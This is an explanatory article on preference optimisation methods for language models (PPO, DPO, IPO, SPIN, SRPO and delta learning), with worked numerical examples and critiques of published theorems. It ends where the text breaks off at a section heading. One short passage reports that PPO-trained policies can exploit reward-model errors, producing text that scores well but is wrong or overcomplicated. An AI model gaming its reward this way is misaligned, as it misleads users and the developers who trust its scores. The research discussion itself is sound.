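# Training language models to revise their own outputs for preference optimisation

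## What do PPO, DPO and IPO learn from?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements that one answer is better than another. Developers use it late in training, when a model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or less harmful. The data consists of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer people (or, quite often, another AI model) preferred. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and identity preference optimisation (IPO) are three methods that appear often in the research. They have nearly the same goals and differ mostly in what they learn from during training.

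### From raw text to preference pairs

A pretrained model has learned from a vast quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Given the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue", it may well continue with a list of further questions for six-year-olds, because web pages contain lists like that. The remaining stages of training teach it to answer the prompt instead.

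*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI applied those stages to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. For the sky prompt, a contractor might write a short, friendly paragraph about sunlight bouncing off the air, and training would then raise the probability of that paragraph token by token. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a completion (the text a model produces in answer to it), then $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to that completion. Researchers call the model $\pi$ a policy. SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y|x)$, averaged over the demonstrations.

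The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked four to nine of them at a time. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a chosen completion and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so preference labels are noisy.

Preference training, the last stage, used PPO and another 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked answers. Contractors preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's.

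### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some link between "people preferred this one" and a number it can push up or down. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every completion has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one completion to the other:

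$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the friendly paragraph about the sky has a reward of 2 and a correct but dry lecture on light scattering has a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so about 73 people in 100 would prefer the paragraph. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the gap matters. With a gap of 3, about 95 in 100 would prefer it.

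This assumption about people can fail. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Nash Optimization* that people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no assignment of one score per answer can reproduce. The formula also requires an infinite reward gap if everyone prefers one answer, and IPO was created to address this problem.

### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

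Given a reward, the obvious plan is to train the model to produce high-reward completions. In practice developers also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. They keep a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one that SFT produced, as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

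The first term is the average reward of completions written by the model being trained. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over those same completions. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts more weight on completions that are unlikely under the reference policy. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, justify the penalty on the grounds that a learned reward is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and that without a penalty the policy may collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

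This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The normaliser $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible completions, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted towards completions with higher reward. Suppose the two sky answers are the only possible completions, and the reference model writes the friendly paragraph (reward 2) 20% of the time and the lecture (reward 1) 80% of the time. The optimal policy writes the paragraph about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for real language, because the sum runs over every possible text, so PPO, DPO and IPO each avoid computing it in a different way.

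### PPO scores fresh answers

PPO needs a separate reward model. Developers typically take the SFT model, replace its final layer so that it outputs a single number, and train it on the preference pairs to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen completion (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). This loss is low when chosen completions score well above rejected ones.

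Training then repeats a loop. The current policy writes a new answer to the sky prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. The algorithm then updates the policy to make answers that score better than usual more probable and those that score worse less probable. PPO can use one answer for several updates, but drops it once the policy has changed too much since writing it.

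No person judges the new answers that PPO samples during training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) stress in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the scores come from a model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO therefore uses no more human judgement than a method trained directly on the same pairs, but it adds an estimate of how people would have judged the policy's latest answers.

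### DPO and IPO fit fixed pairs

DPO does away with both the reward model and the loop. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference policy and the pairs:

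$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. Each fraction compares a completion's probability under the current model with its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ again sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

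Suppose the friendly paragraph (chosen) had a log-probability of −40 under the reference model and now has −38, so its log-ratio is +2. The lecture (rejected) has gone from −35 to −36, so its log-ratio is −1. The margin between them is 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid term is $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.574 \approx 0.554$. This is an improvement on the loss before training, when both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Each update raises the chosen completion's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, with larger changes for pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

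IPO is meant to keep the policy close to the reference policy even when the preference data look unanimous. Preference datasets often hold one label per pair, so the chosen answer wins 100% of the time in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, work through a case with two answers, one of which always wins, and a reference policy that splits its probability evenly between them. DPO's optimum puts all the probability on the winner whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy has no effect. Small samples can cause the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, three labelers will still all pick it about half the time.

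IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. In place of a hidden reward it maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the behaviour policy $\mu$, meaning whatever model or people produced the completions in the dataset, minus the usual KL penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, writes the resulting loss in a form that sits neatly beside DPO's:

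$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The symbols mean the same as in DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$ and scale the loss differently, which doesn't move its minimum. The ½ appears because the derivation counts every pair in both orders, with a target of 1 for one order and 0 for the other, and the best compromise is halfway between them. The loss falls to zero when the margin equals $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 if $\beta = 0.1$, and rises again beyond that point.

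| Margin between the two log-ratios | DPO loss, β = 0.1 | IPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 3 (the worked example) | 0.554 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.371 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 20.250 |

In the two-answer case, IPO's optimum gives the winner 62% of the probability when $\beta = 1$ and 99% when $\beta = 0.1$, so the penalty again limits how far the model moves from its reference. But the experiments behind this argument use only a handful of abstract actions and no language model. Developers can also stop DPO early, before the margin grows too large. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, PPO has some accidental protection because reward models underfit their data in practice and never reach the infinite scores that unanimous labels imply.

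### Whose completions are in the data?

On-policy data are completions that the model samples from itself during training. Off-policy data are completions from any other source, such as an older version of the model, a stronger model or a person. PPO trains on on-policy data. In their standard form, DPO and IPO are offline methods, which train on a fixed dataset without sampling new completions. Rosset and colleagues describe an intermediate approach called batched on-policy training. The current model writes a large batch of answers, the answers are labelled, and the model trains on the whole batch before writing the next.

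Ideally, the reference policy generates the pairs for DPO. People often reuse public datasets that another model generated, so the pairs match the reference policy poorly. Rafailov and colleagues address this by first running SFT on the chosen completions, so that the reference policy at least resembles the data.

Tajwar and colleagues compared methods on toy problems and two standard preference datasets. Methods that sample on-policy, or that push down the probability of bad answers as DPO does, generally beat methods that only imitate good ones. On-policy sampling helped most when the best answers were improbable under the reference policy, and offline imitation could do well when good answers were already likely. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, reports that offline training made policies better at telling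 which of two answers people prefer but worse at writing good answers, while online training did the reverse. Differences in the coverage or quality of the data could not by themselves explain the gap between online and offline performance.

### Exposure bias

SFT has a related mismatch, called exposure bias. During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the tokens before it, which a competent person wrote. In use, it predicts each token from those it has already generated, including any mistakes. If the explanation of the sky begins "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea", the model has to continue from a kind of error that its demonstrations never contained.

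In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) use a bound from imitation learning to show how bad exposure bias can get. If a model makes an average error of $\epsilon$ per token on human-written contexts, its total excess error over $T$ tokens of its own writing lies between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. For 100 tokens and an error of 0.01, the range is 1 to 100. In their tests on a small GPT-2 model, errors grew at close to the quadratic rate. Accumulation increased the model's errors by 61% when it always chose the most likely token, and by 39% with ordinary random sampling. Other researchers have disputed that exposure bias matters much, and GPT-2 is a very old model.

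Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists in only some models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the models made at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason at length before answering were unaffected.

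One remedy is to train a model on the contexts it creates, as in on-policy distillation. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes this as a student model writing a completion and a teacher model supplying a target for every token. Another remedy is to teach the model to repair a flawed draft, which is how *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) motivates its method, SRPO.

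### How researchers score the results

Prompts like "explain why the sky is blue" have no answer key, so researchers mostly report win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to a fixed opponent's. Ouyang and colleagues used human judges, but most later work uses a strong language model, which is far cheaper.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The judge outputs a probability of preferring the tested model, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. Early scores depended heavily on answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that predicts the judge's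 preference from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then calculates the win rate with the length difference set to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length control only partly corrects for the effect of answer length on scores. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled score from 23% to 29%. A lead of a few points for one training method over another is therefore somewhat suspect if the two methods also produce answers of different lengths.

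Arena-Hard uses 500 tougher prompts, many of them technical, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. A Bradley-Terry fit then converts the 1,000 verdicts into a score. The benchmark could confidently separate 87% of model pairs, compared with 23% for MT-Bench, an older test.

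A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent and the judge. Papers often use their own instead of the defaults, and a 56% win rate against a small open model is not equivalent to 56% against GPT-4. The default opponents on both benchmarks date from 2023 and are weak by current standards, so the scores are most useful for comparing two ways of training the same model.

### "Say this" and "this is better than that"

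*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) presents the SFT and DPO losses side by side. The SFT loss contains one completion, and training on it raises the probability of everything in that demonstration, including its faults. The DPO loss contains two completions and depends only on how much the log-probability of one has changed relative to the other.

In the worked example, the chosen paragraph's log-probability rose from −40 to −38 and the rejected lecture's fell from −35 to −36. Suppose both had fallen, the paragraph to −42 and the lecture to −40. The margin would still be 3, so the DPO loss would still be 0.554 and the IPO loss still 0.04. By the standard of SFT, however, the policy would have got worse, since the paragraph would be less likely than at the start. The lost probability would have gone to completions outside the pair, which no labeler has compared with anything.

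However, comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov and colleagues note. A labeler who could not write a good explanation of the sky for a six-year-old can usually still pick the better of two explanations.

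## Do these methods assume that ideal completions are available?

PPO, DPO and IPO don't need anyone to supply an ideal completion, meaning the answer that people would prefer to every other for a given prompt. A labeler who chooses between two bad explanations of the sky still produces a usable preference pair. The complaint that preference optimisation "assumes ideal answers" could mean that the data must contain ideal completions, that the method aims at the ideal completion whether or not anyone has written it, or that the method can reach answers better than those in its data.

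| Method | Must the data contain ideal completions? | What does it aim at? | Can it write better answers than its data contain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | High-reward answers near the reference policy | Yes, if the reward model scores them accurately |
| DPO | No | The same, with a reward implied by the pairs | Sometimes, but the loss does not direct it there |
| IPO | No | Answers that usually beat those of the behaviour policy | As for DPO |

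### What the pairs contain

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on a dialogue dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unnamed language model. The chosen response only had to be better than the other one. The losses likewise depend only on how the two responses compare.

Ignoring absolute quality can do harm. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) imagine a dataset whose chosen answers deserve about 8 out of 10 and whose rejected answers deserve 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen answers more probable. They give UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, as a real example, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of its chosen answers.

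That figure is based on the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, so it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, and the best of four from weak models will sometimes be better than a stronger model's typical answer. Still, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a small model even in 2024, so most of these winners are probably far from ideal.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues respond with losses that let the developer decide whether training should raise or lower the probability of each answer. One version raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Another, for models already better than their data, lowers both probabilities but lowers the rejected answer's more.

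### What the objectives aim at

PPO and DPO share an objective, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: A, B and an ideal answer C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The best policy under this objective writes C 53% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 97% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. The probability of C approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so PPO and DPO aim towards the ideal completion, but the penalty keeps them from always producing it.

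IPO trains a model to produce answers that are preferred over those from the behaviour policy, so the answer it ranks highest depends on which policy generated the data. An answer that narrowly beats every alternative can rank below one that beats a common weak answer by a wide margin.

An ideal completion might not exist, since in a preference cycle every answer loses to some other. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO also has trouble with preferences that have a clear winner. Suppose 73% of people prefer C to A and 73% prefer A to B. The log-odds of each preference are about 1. If a single score per answer explains both, the log-odds for C over B must be about 2, which means that 88% prefer C to B. If the real figure is 73% again, no set of scores fits all three preferences, even though most people prefer C to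 either alternative. A larger model can't remove this error, because it comes from assuming one score per answer.

### The case against predicting the best answer

Choi and colleagues motivate SRPO by arguing that standard preference methods try to predict the most preferred completion directly, which is hard because completions range over the whole of human language. The most preferred completion is also unlikely to be in the dataset, especially if language models wrote the data. But preference pairs do show how better answers differ from worse ones, so they argue that a model should learn to improve a given answer and then do so repeatedly to approach the ideal.

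The claim about the dataset is the best supported, and the UltraFeedback figure is consistent with it. One reason Choi and colleagues give for the claim is that language models fall short of human quality, which is a weak reason now and was already doubtful for some tasks in 2023. But the claim doesn't depend on that reason, because a handful of samples from any writer, human or machine, will almost never include the best possible text.

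Their description of standard methods is only partly right. The shared objective of PPO and DPO does favour the best answer as $\beta$ shrinks, but DPO's loss trains the model to change the relative probability of two answers that are both in the data, not to predict the best one. The absence of the ideal completion is therefore an objection to DPO only with a further argument that training on the available answers can't lead the model to better ones.

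Choi and colleagues assert that improving an answer is easier than producing the best one, calling it the "more natural and intuitive" task, but they neither prove this nor run an experiment that isolates it. The claim is plausible, since a draft supplies much of the content and the model can keep the parts that work. But a reviser trained on ordinary preference pairs has no ideal completions to learn from either. Its targets are the same chosen answers that DPO uses, so it too has to extrapolate. Choi and colleagues also assert, without proof, that repeated revision moves steadily towards the ideal.

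### PPO relies on its reward model

PPO can find better answers than those in its preference data because it scores answers that the policy has just written. Suppose labelers have compared only A with B, but the reward model correctly gives C a reward of 2. With $\beta = 1$, PPO's best policy raises the probability of C from 20% to 53%. If the reward model mistakenly gives C a reward of −1, the best policy cuts that probability to 5%.

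Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on two big approximations, one of which is the assumption that a reward model trained on the collected answers will also be accurate for the different answers that the policy samples. When it isn't, PPO can learn to exploit the errors. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) note in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the result is often text that scores well but is wrong or needlessly complicated.

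The evidence is mixed on whether PPO or DPO works better. Xu and colleagues found that carefully tuned PPO beat DPO in all their dialogue and programming tests. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did better at summarising Reddit posts, where its summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

### What happens to an answer nobody compared?

DPO has no separate reward model to score C, so any information about C has to come from pairs that don't include it. Pan and colleagues conclude from their Theorem 4.1 that a step of DPO training does not change the probability of a high-reward answer that appears in none of the comparisons.

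The proof treats the log-ratio of each answer, $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, as an independent variable. The DPO loss contains only the log-ratios of answers in the data, so its derivative with respect to C's log-ratio is indeed zero. But the log-ratios can't vary independently, because probabilities have to add up to one. Raising A's log-ratio by 1 and lowering B's by 1, while leaving C's unchanged, gives probabilities of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.20, which add up to 1.20.

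A softmax avoids the problem. It gives each answer an unrestricted number called a logit and computes

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of answer $y$. Suppose the model can set each logit freely and the data contain only "A beats B". The denominator cancels from the DPO loss, so training raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. C's probability changes anyway, because the denominator changes:

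| Answer | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 0.30 | +1 | 0.68 |
| B (rejected) | 0.50 | −1 | 0.15 |
| C (ideal, never compared) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |

C has lost a sixth of its probability although nobody has judged it. For logit changes smaller than about 0.5, however, C gains slightly, peaking at 20.5%, because B loses more probability than A gains. With a single unanimous label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so A eventually approaches 100% and C approaches zero. IPO stops at its target margin, which leaves C with about 5% if $\beta = 0.1$ and 20.5% if $\beta = 1$.

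The theorem's conclusion should therefore be weaker. An answer outside the data gets no training signal of its own, and its probability changes only as a side effect of training on the answers in the data. Pan and colleagues draw the practical advice from the theorem that the data should include good answers, and this advice still holds.

For answers in the data, they prove that an answer's probability rises if the model underestimates how often that answer beats its opponents in the dataset, and falls if the model overestimates this. A good answer can therefore lose probability because the model already rates it too highly. This proof uses the same separate dials, so its conclusion can also fail when the denominator shifts.

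### Real networks share parameters

A language model generates every answer token by token with the same weights, rather than having a separate logit for each complete answer. If A and C both begin "Sunlight bounces off the air", an update that makes this opening more likely in A also makes it more likely in C. If C resembles the rejected answer, training may make C less likely. Whether DPO makes an unseen ideal completion more likely therefore depends on how the network generalises, which neither the loss nor the theorem determines.

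Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, even though there was no evidence that the answer was good. Shared parameters may explain this increase, though a change in the softmax denominator could also contribute.

They also give a more extreme example, which other researchers dispute. The reference policy produces two answers with equal probability and never produces a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. Any policy that never produces the second answer minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces the third answer 90% of the time. PPO's objective rules this out, because its penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference policy never produces.

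*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses a similar three-answer case to prove that a policy can fit the rewards of the covered answers almost perfectly and still be infinitely bad by PPO's objective. A tiny probability on the uncovered answer is enough. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replies that training would not reach such a policy, because an answer that starts with zero probability and never appears in the data stays at zero. The bad policies do minimise the loss, but ordinary training doesn't reach them from that starting point. The dispute matters less for real models, whose softmax gives every possible text some probability.

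Measurements on language models suggest that DPO often moves probability outside its pairs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers during training and found a gradual decline. *3D-Properties* (2024) also describes both answers tending to become less likely while tokens absent from the pairs become more likely. The lost probability might go to better answers or to irrelevant ones, so Wills and colleagues do not treat success at fitting preferences as proof that a model writes better answers.

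### DPO's optimum favours what winners have and losers lack

Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss (their Theorem 4.3). Let $\pi_w(y|x)$ be the share of answer $y$ among the chosen completions for a prompt, and $\pi_l(y|x)$ its share among the rejected ones. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

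The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". DPO starts from the reference policy and favours answers that are more common among winners than among losers. Suppose that C does appear in the data this time, with these shares:

| Answer | Reference policy | Share of chosen | Share of rejected | Ratio | DPO optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | 25% | 1.4 | 20.6% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 70% | 0.43 | 10.5% |
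| C | 20% | 35% | 5% | 7 | 68.8% |

A and C are equally common among the chosen answers, but C is rarely rejected, so the optimum gives C a much higher probability. A model that only imitated the chosen answers would write C 35% of the time. DPO can therefore do better than the average chosen answer by concentrating on the best of them. For an answer that appears in neither column, the ratio is 0/0, so the formula does not determine its probability.

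Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers fundamentally limits DPO. In their clearest case, $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy. The distribution of rejected answers then cancels with the reference policy, and the optimum is exactly the distribution of chosen answers. But Pan and colleagues also observe that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises each ratio to the tenth power, and C takes virtually all the probability in the example. The formula's limit is then closer to the best answer in the data than to the average chosen one.

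The derivation also assumes that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently for each prompt. In practice, though, an answer is "chosen" because it beat the particular answer it was paired with. Pan and colleagues present the result as free of the Bradley-Terry assumption, but independence implies that assumption. If the two draws are independent, the odds that A beats B are the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for A divided by the same ratio for B, which is exactly a Bradley-Terry model with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward.

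Rafailov and colleagues found some evidence that DPO can beat its chosen answers. On the dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the DPO-trained model's answers to the chosen answers in the test set more often than not. SFT on the chosen answers alone did not achieve this. The improvement didn't carry over to every kind of text. When they tested the DPO model trained on Reddit summaries on news articles, it beat the reference summaries only 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the PPO model.

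### When DPO turns into imitation

In one arrangement DPO does depend on good examples, almost as SFT does. A person or a stronger model writes the chosen answers in advance, and the model in training keeps supplying fresh rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show (in Theorem 4.5) that for small $\beta$ the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\!\left(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_w|x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

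The first term in the brackets is the SFT loss on the chosen answers, and the second is the usual penalty for drifting. The rejected answers almost drop out because they are samples from the model itself. DPO pushes them down, but pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model writes it has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to one.

DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two log-ratios. The approximation replaces this weight with the straight line $\frac12 - \frac{\beta m}{4}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 3, the exact weight is 0.426 and the line gives 0.425. At a margin of 50, the exact weight is 0.007 and the line gives −0.75, which has the wrong sign. The equivalence with SFT is therefore close early in training but may fail later if margins grow large. The proof also assumes that the chosen and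 rejected answers are independent, which is more reasonable here because different writers produce them.

SFT doesn't strictly require ideal completions, but its loss doesn't reward the model for improving on the demonstrations. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, and the data don't indicate whether one demonstration is better than another.

### SPIN always prefers the demonstration

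*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) builds the same preference for demonstrations into a DPO-like loss. Its method, SPIN, starts with an SFT model and the demonstrations used to train it. In each round, the model answers the prompts again, and SPIN pairs each new answer with the demonstration, always treating the demonstration as chosen and the model's answer as rejected. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which writes the rejected answers for the next round.

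In one SPIN example, the prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration suggests buses, with a caveat about having no current data, while the model's answer gives precise percentages that are probably invented. After one round of training, the model describes the options without made-up figures. The automatic label, which favours the demonstration, was sensible here. But no person or judge model compares the two answers, so SPIN would also train the model away from an answer that was better than the demonstration.

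SPIN's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference policy and a parameter $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If $p_t$ is the model at round $t$ and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of demonstrations, the ideal result of the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(y|x) \propto p_t(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{p_t(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This is Pan and colleagues' formula with demonstrations as winners and the model's own answers as losers. With $\lambda = 1$, one perfect round would reproduce the demonstrations' distribution. With $\lambda = 2$, each round would halve the gap between the model's log-odds for any two answers and the demonstrations' log-odds. With $\lambda$ below 1, the model would overshoot the demonstrations' distribution. Once the model's distribution matches the demonstrations', the ratio is 1 for every answer and learning stops.

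Chen and colleagues ran SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts from its own SFT data. The average score on six standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the gains kept shrinking towards zero. Two more passes of ordinary SFT added less than 1%.

This seems to conflict with the near-equivalence that Pan and colleagues derive, since SPIN also uses fixed chosen answers and rejected answers from the model. One possible explanation is that SPIN samples its rejected answers only once per round. As the model changes, those answers no longer represent its current outputs, so their effect no longer cancels. Large margins would also weaken the equivalence.

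Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations limits the model's performance. In their own experiments, the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that its creators generated with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the limit was set by the quality of those models' outputs rather than by human performance.

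## How good does the preferred completion have to be?

A chosen completion can be worse than what the model already writes and still improve the model, as long as it is clearly better than the rejected one. Better chosen completions often help more, but two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the quality gap between the two completions even when both are weak. Pan and colleagues (2025) conclude from their experiments that the quality of the chosen completion matters most and the gap matters little. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

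### Preferring three bold headings to two

Geng and colleagues call the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers the "delta", and their idea "delta learning". They propose that a model can surpass the quality of some chosen answers by training on the contrast between them and worse ones, even when imitating the chosen answers would not help.

Their simplest test defines quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average when a prompt asked for bold sections. They then trained it on answers with fixed numbers of sections:

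| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 "preferred" to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers pulled the model down towards three. DPO on the same answers, paired with two-section ones, pushed it far above anything in the data. The last two rows show that the direction of the gap caused the change, rather than DPO training in general. (Oddly, SFT on nine-section answers also overshot.)

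The model that wrote 81 bold sections had turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs trained it to use more bold sections but didn't indicate how many were enough, so the test shows both that the training works and that it can go too far.

Gains were smaller when the data was less artificial. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that Chatbot Arena rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. DPO raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the same chosen answers cut it to 56.1. Another test used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, even though no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2.

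### A 3-billion-parameter model as teacher

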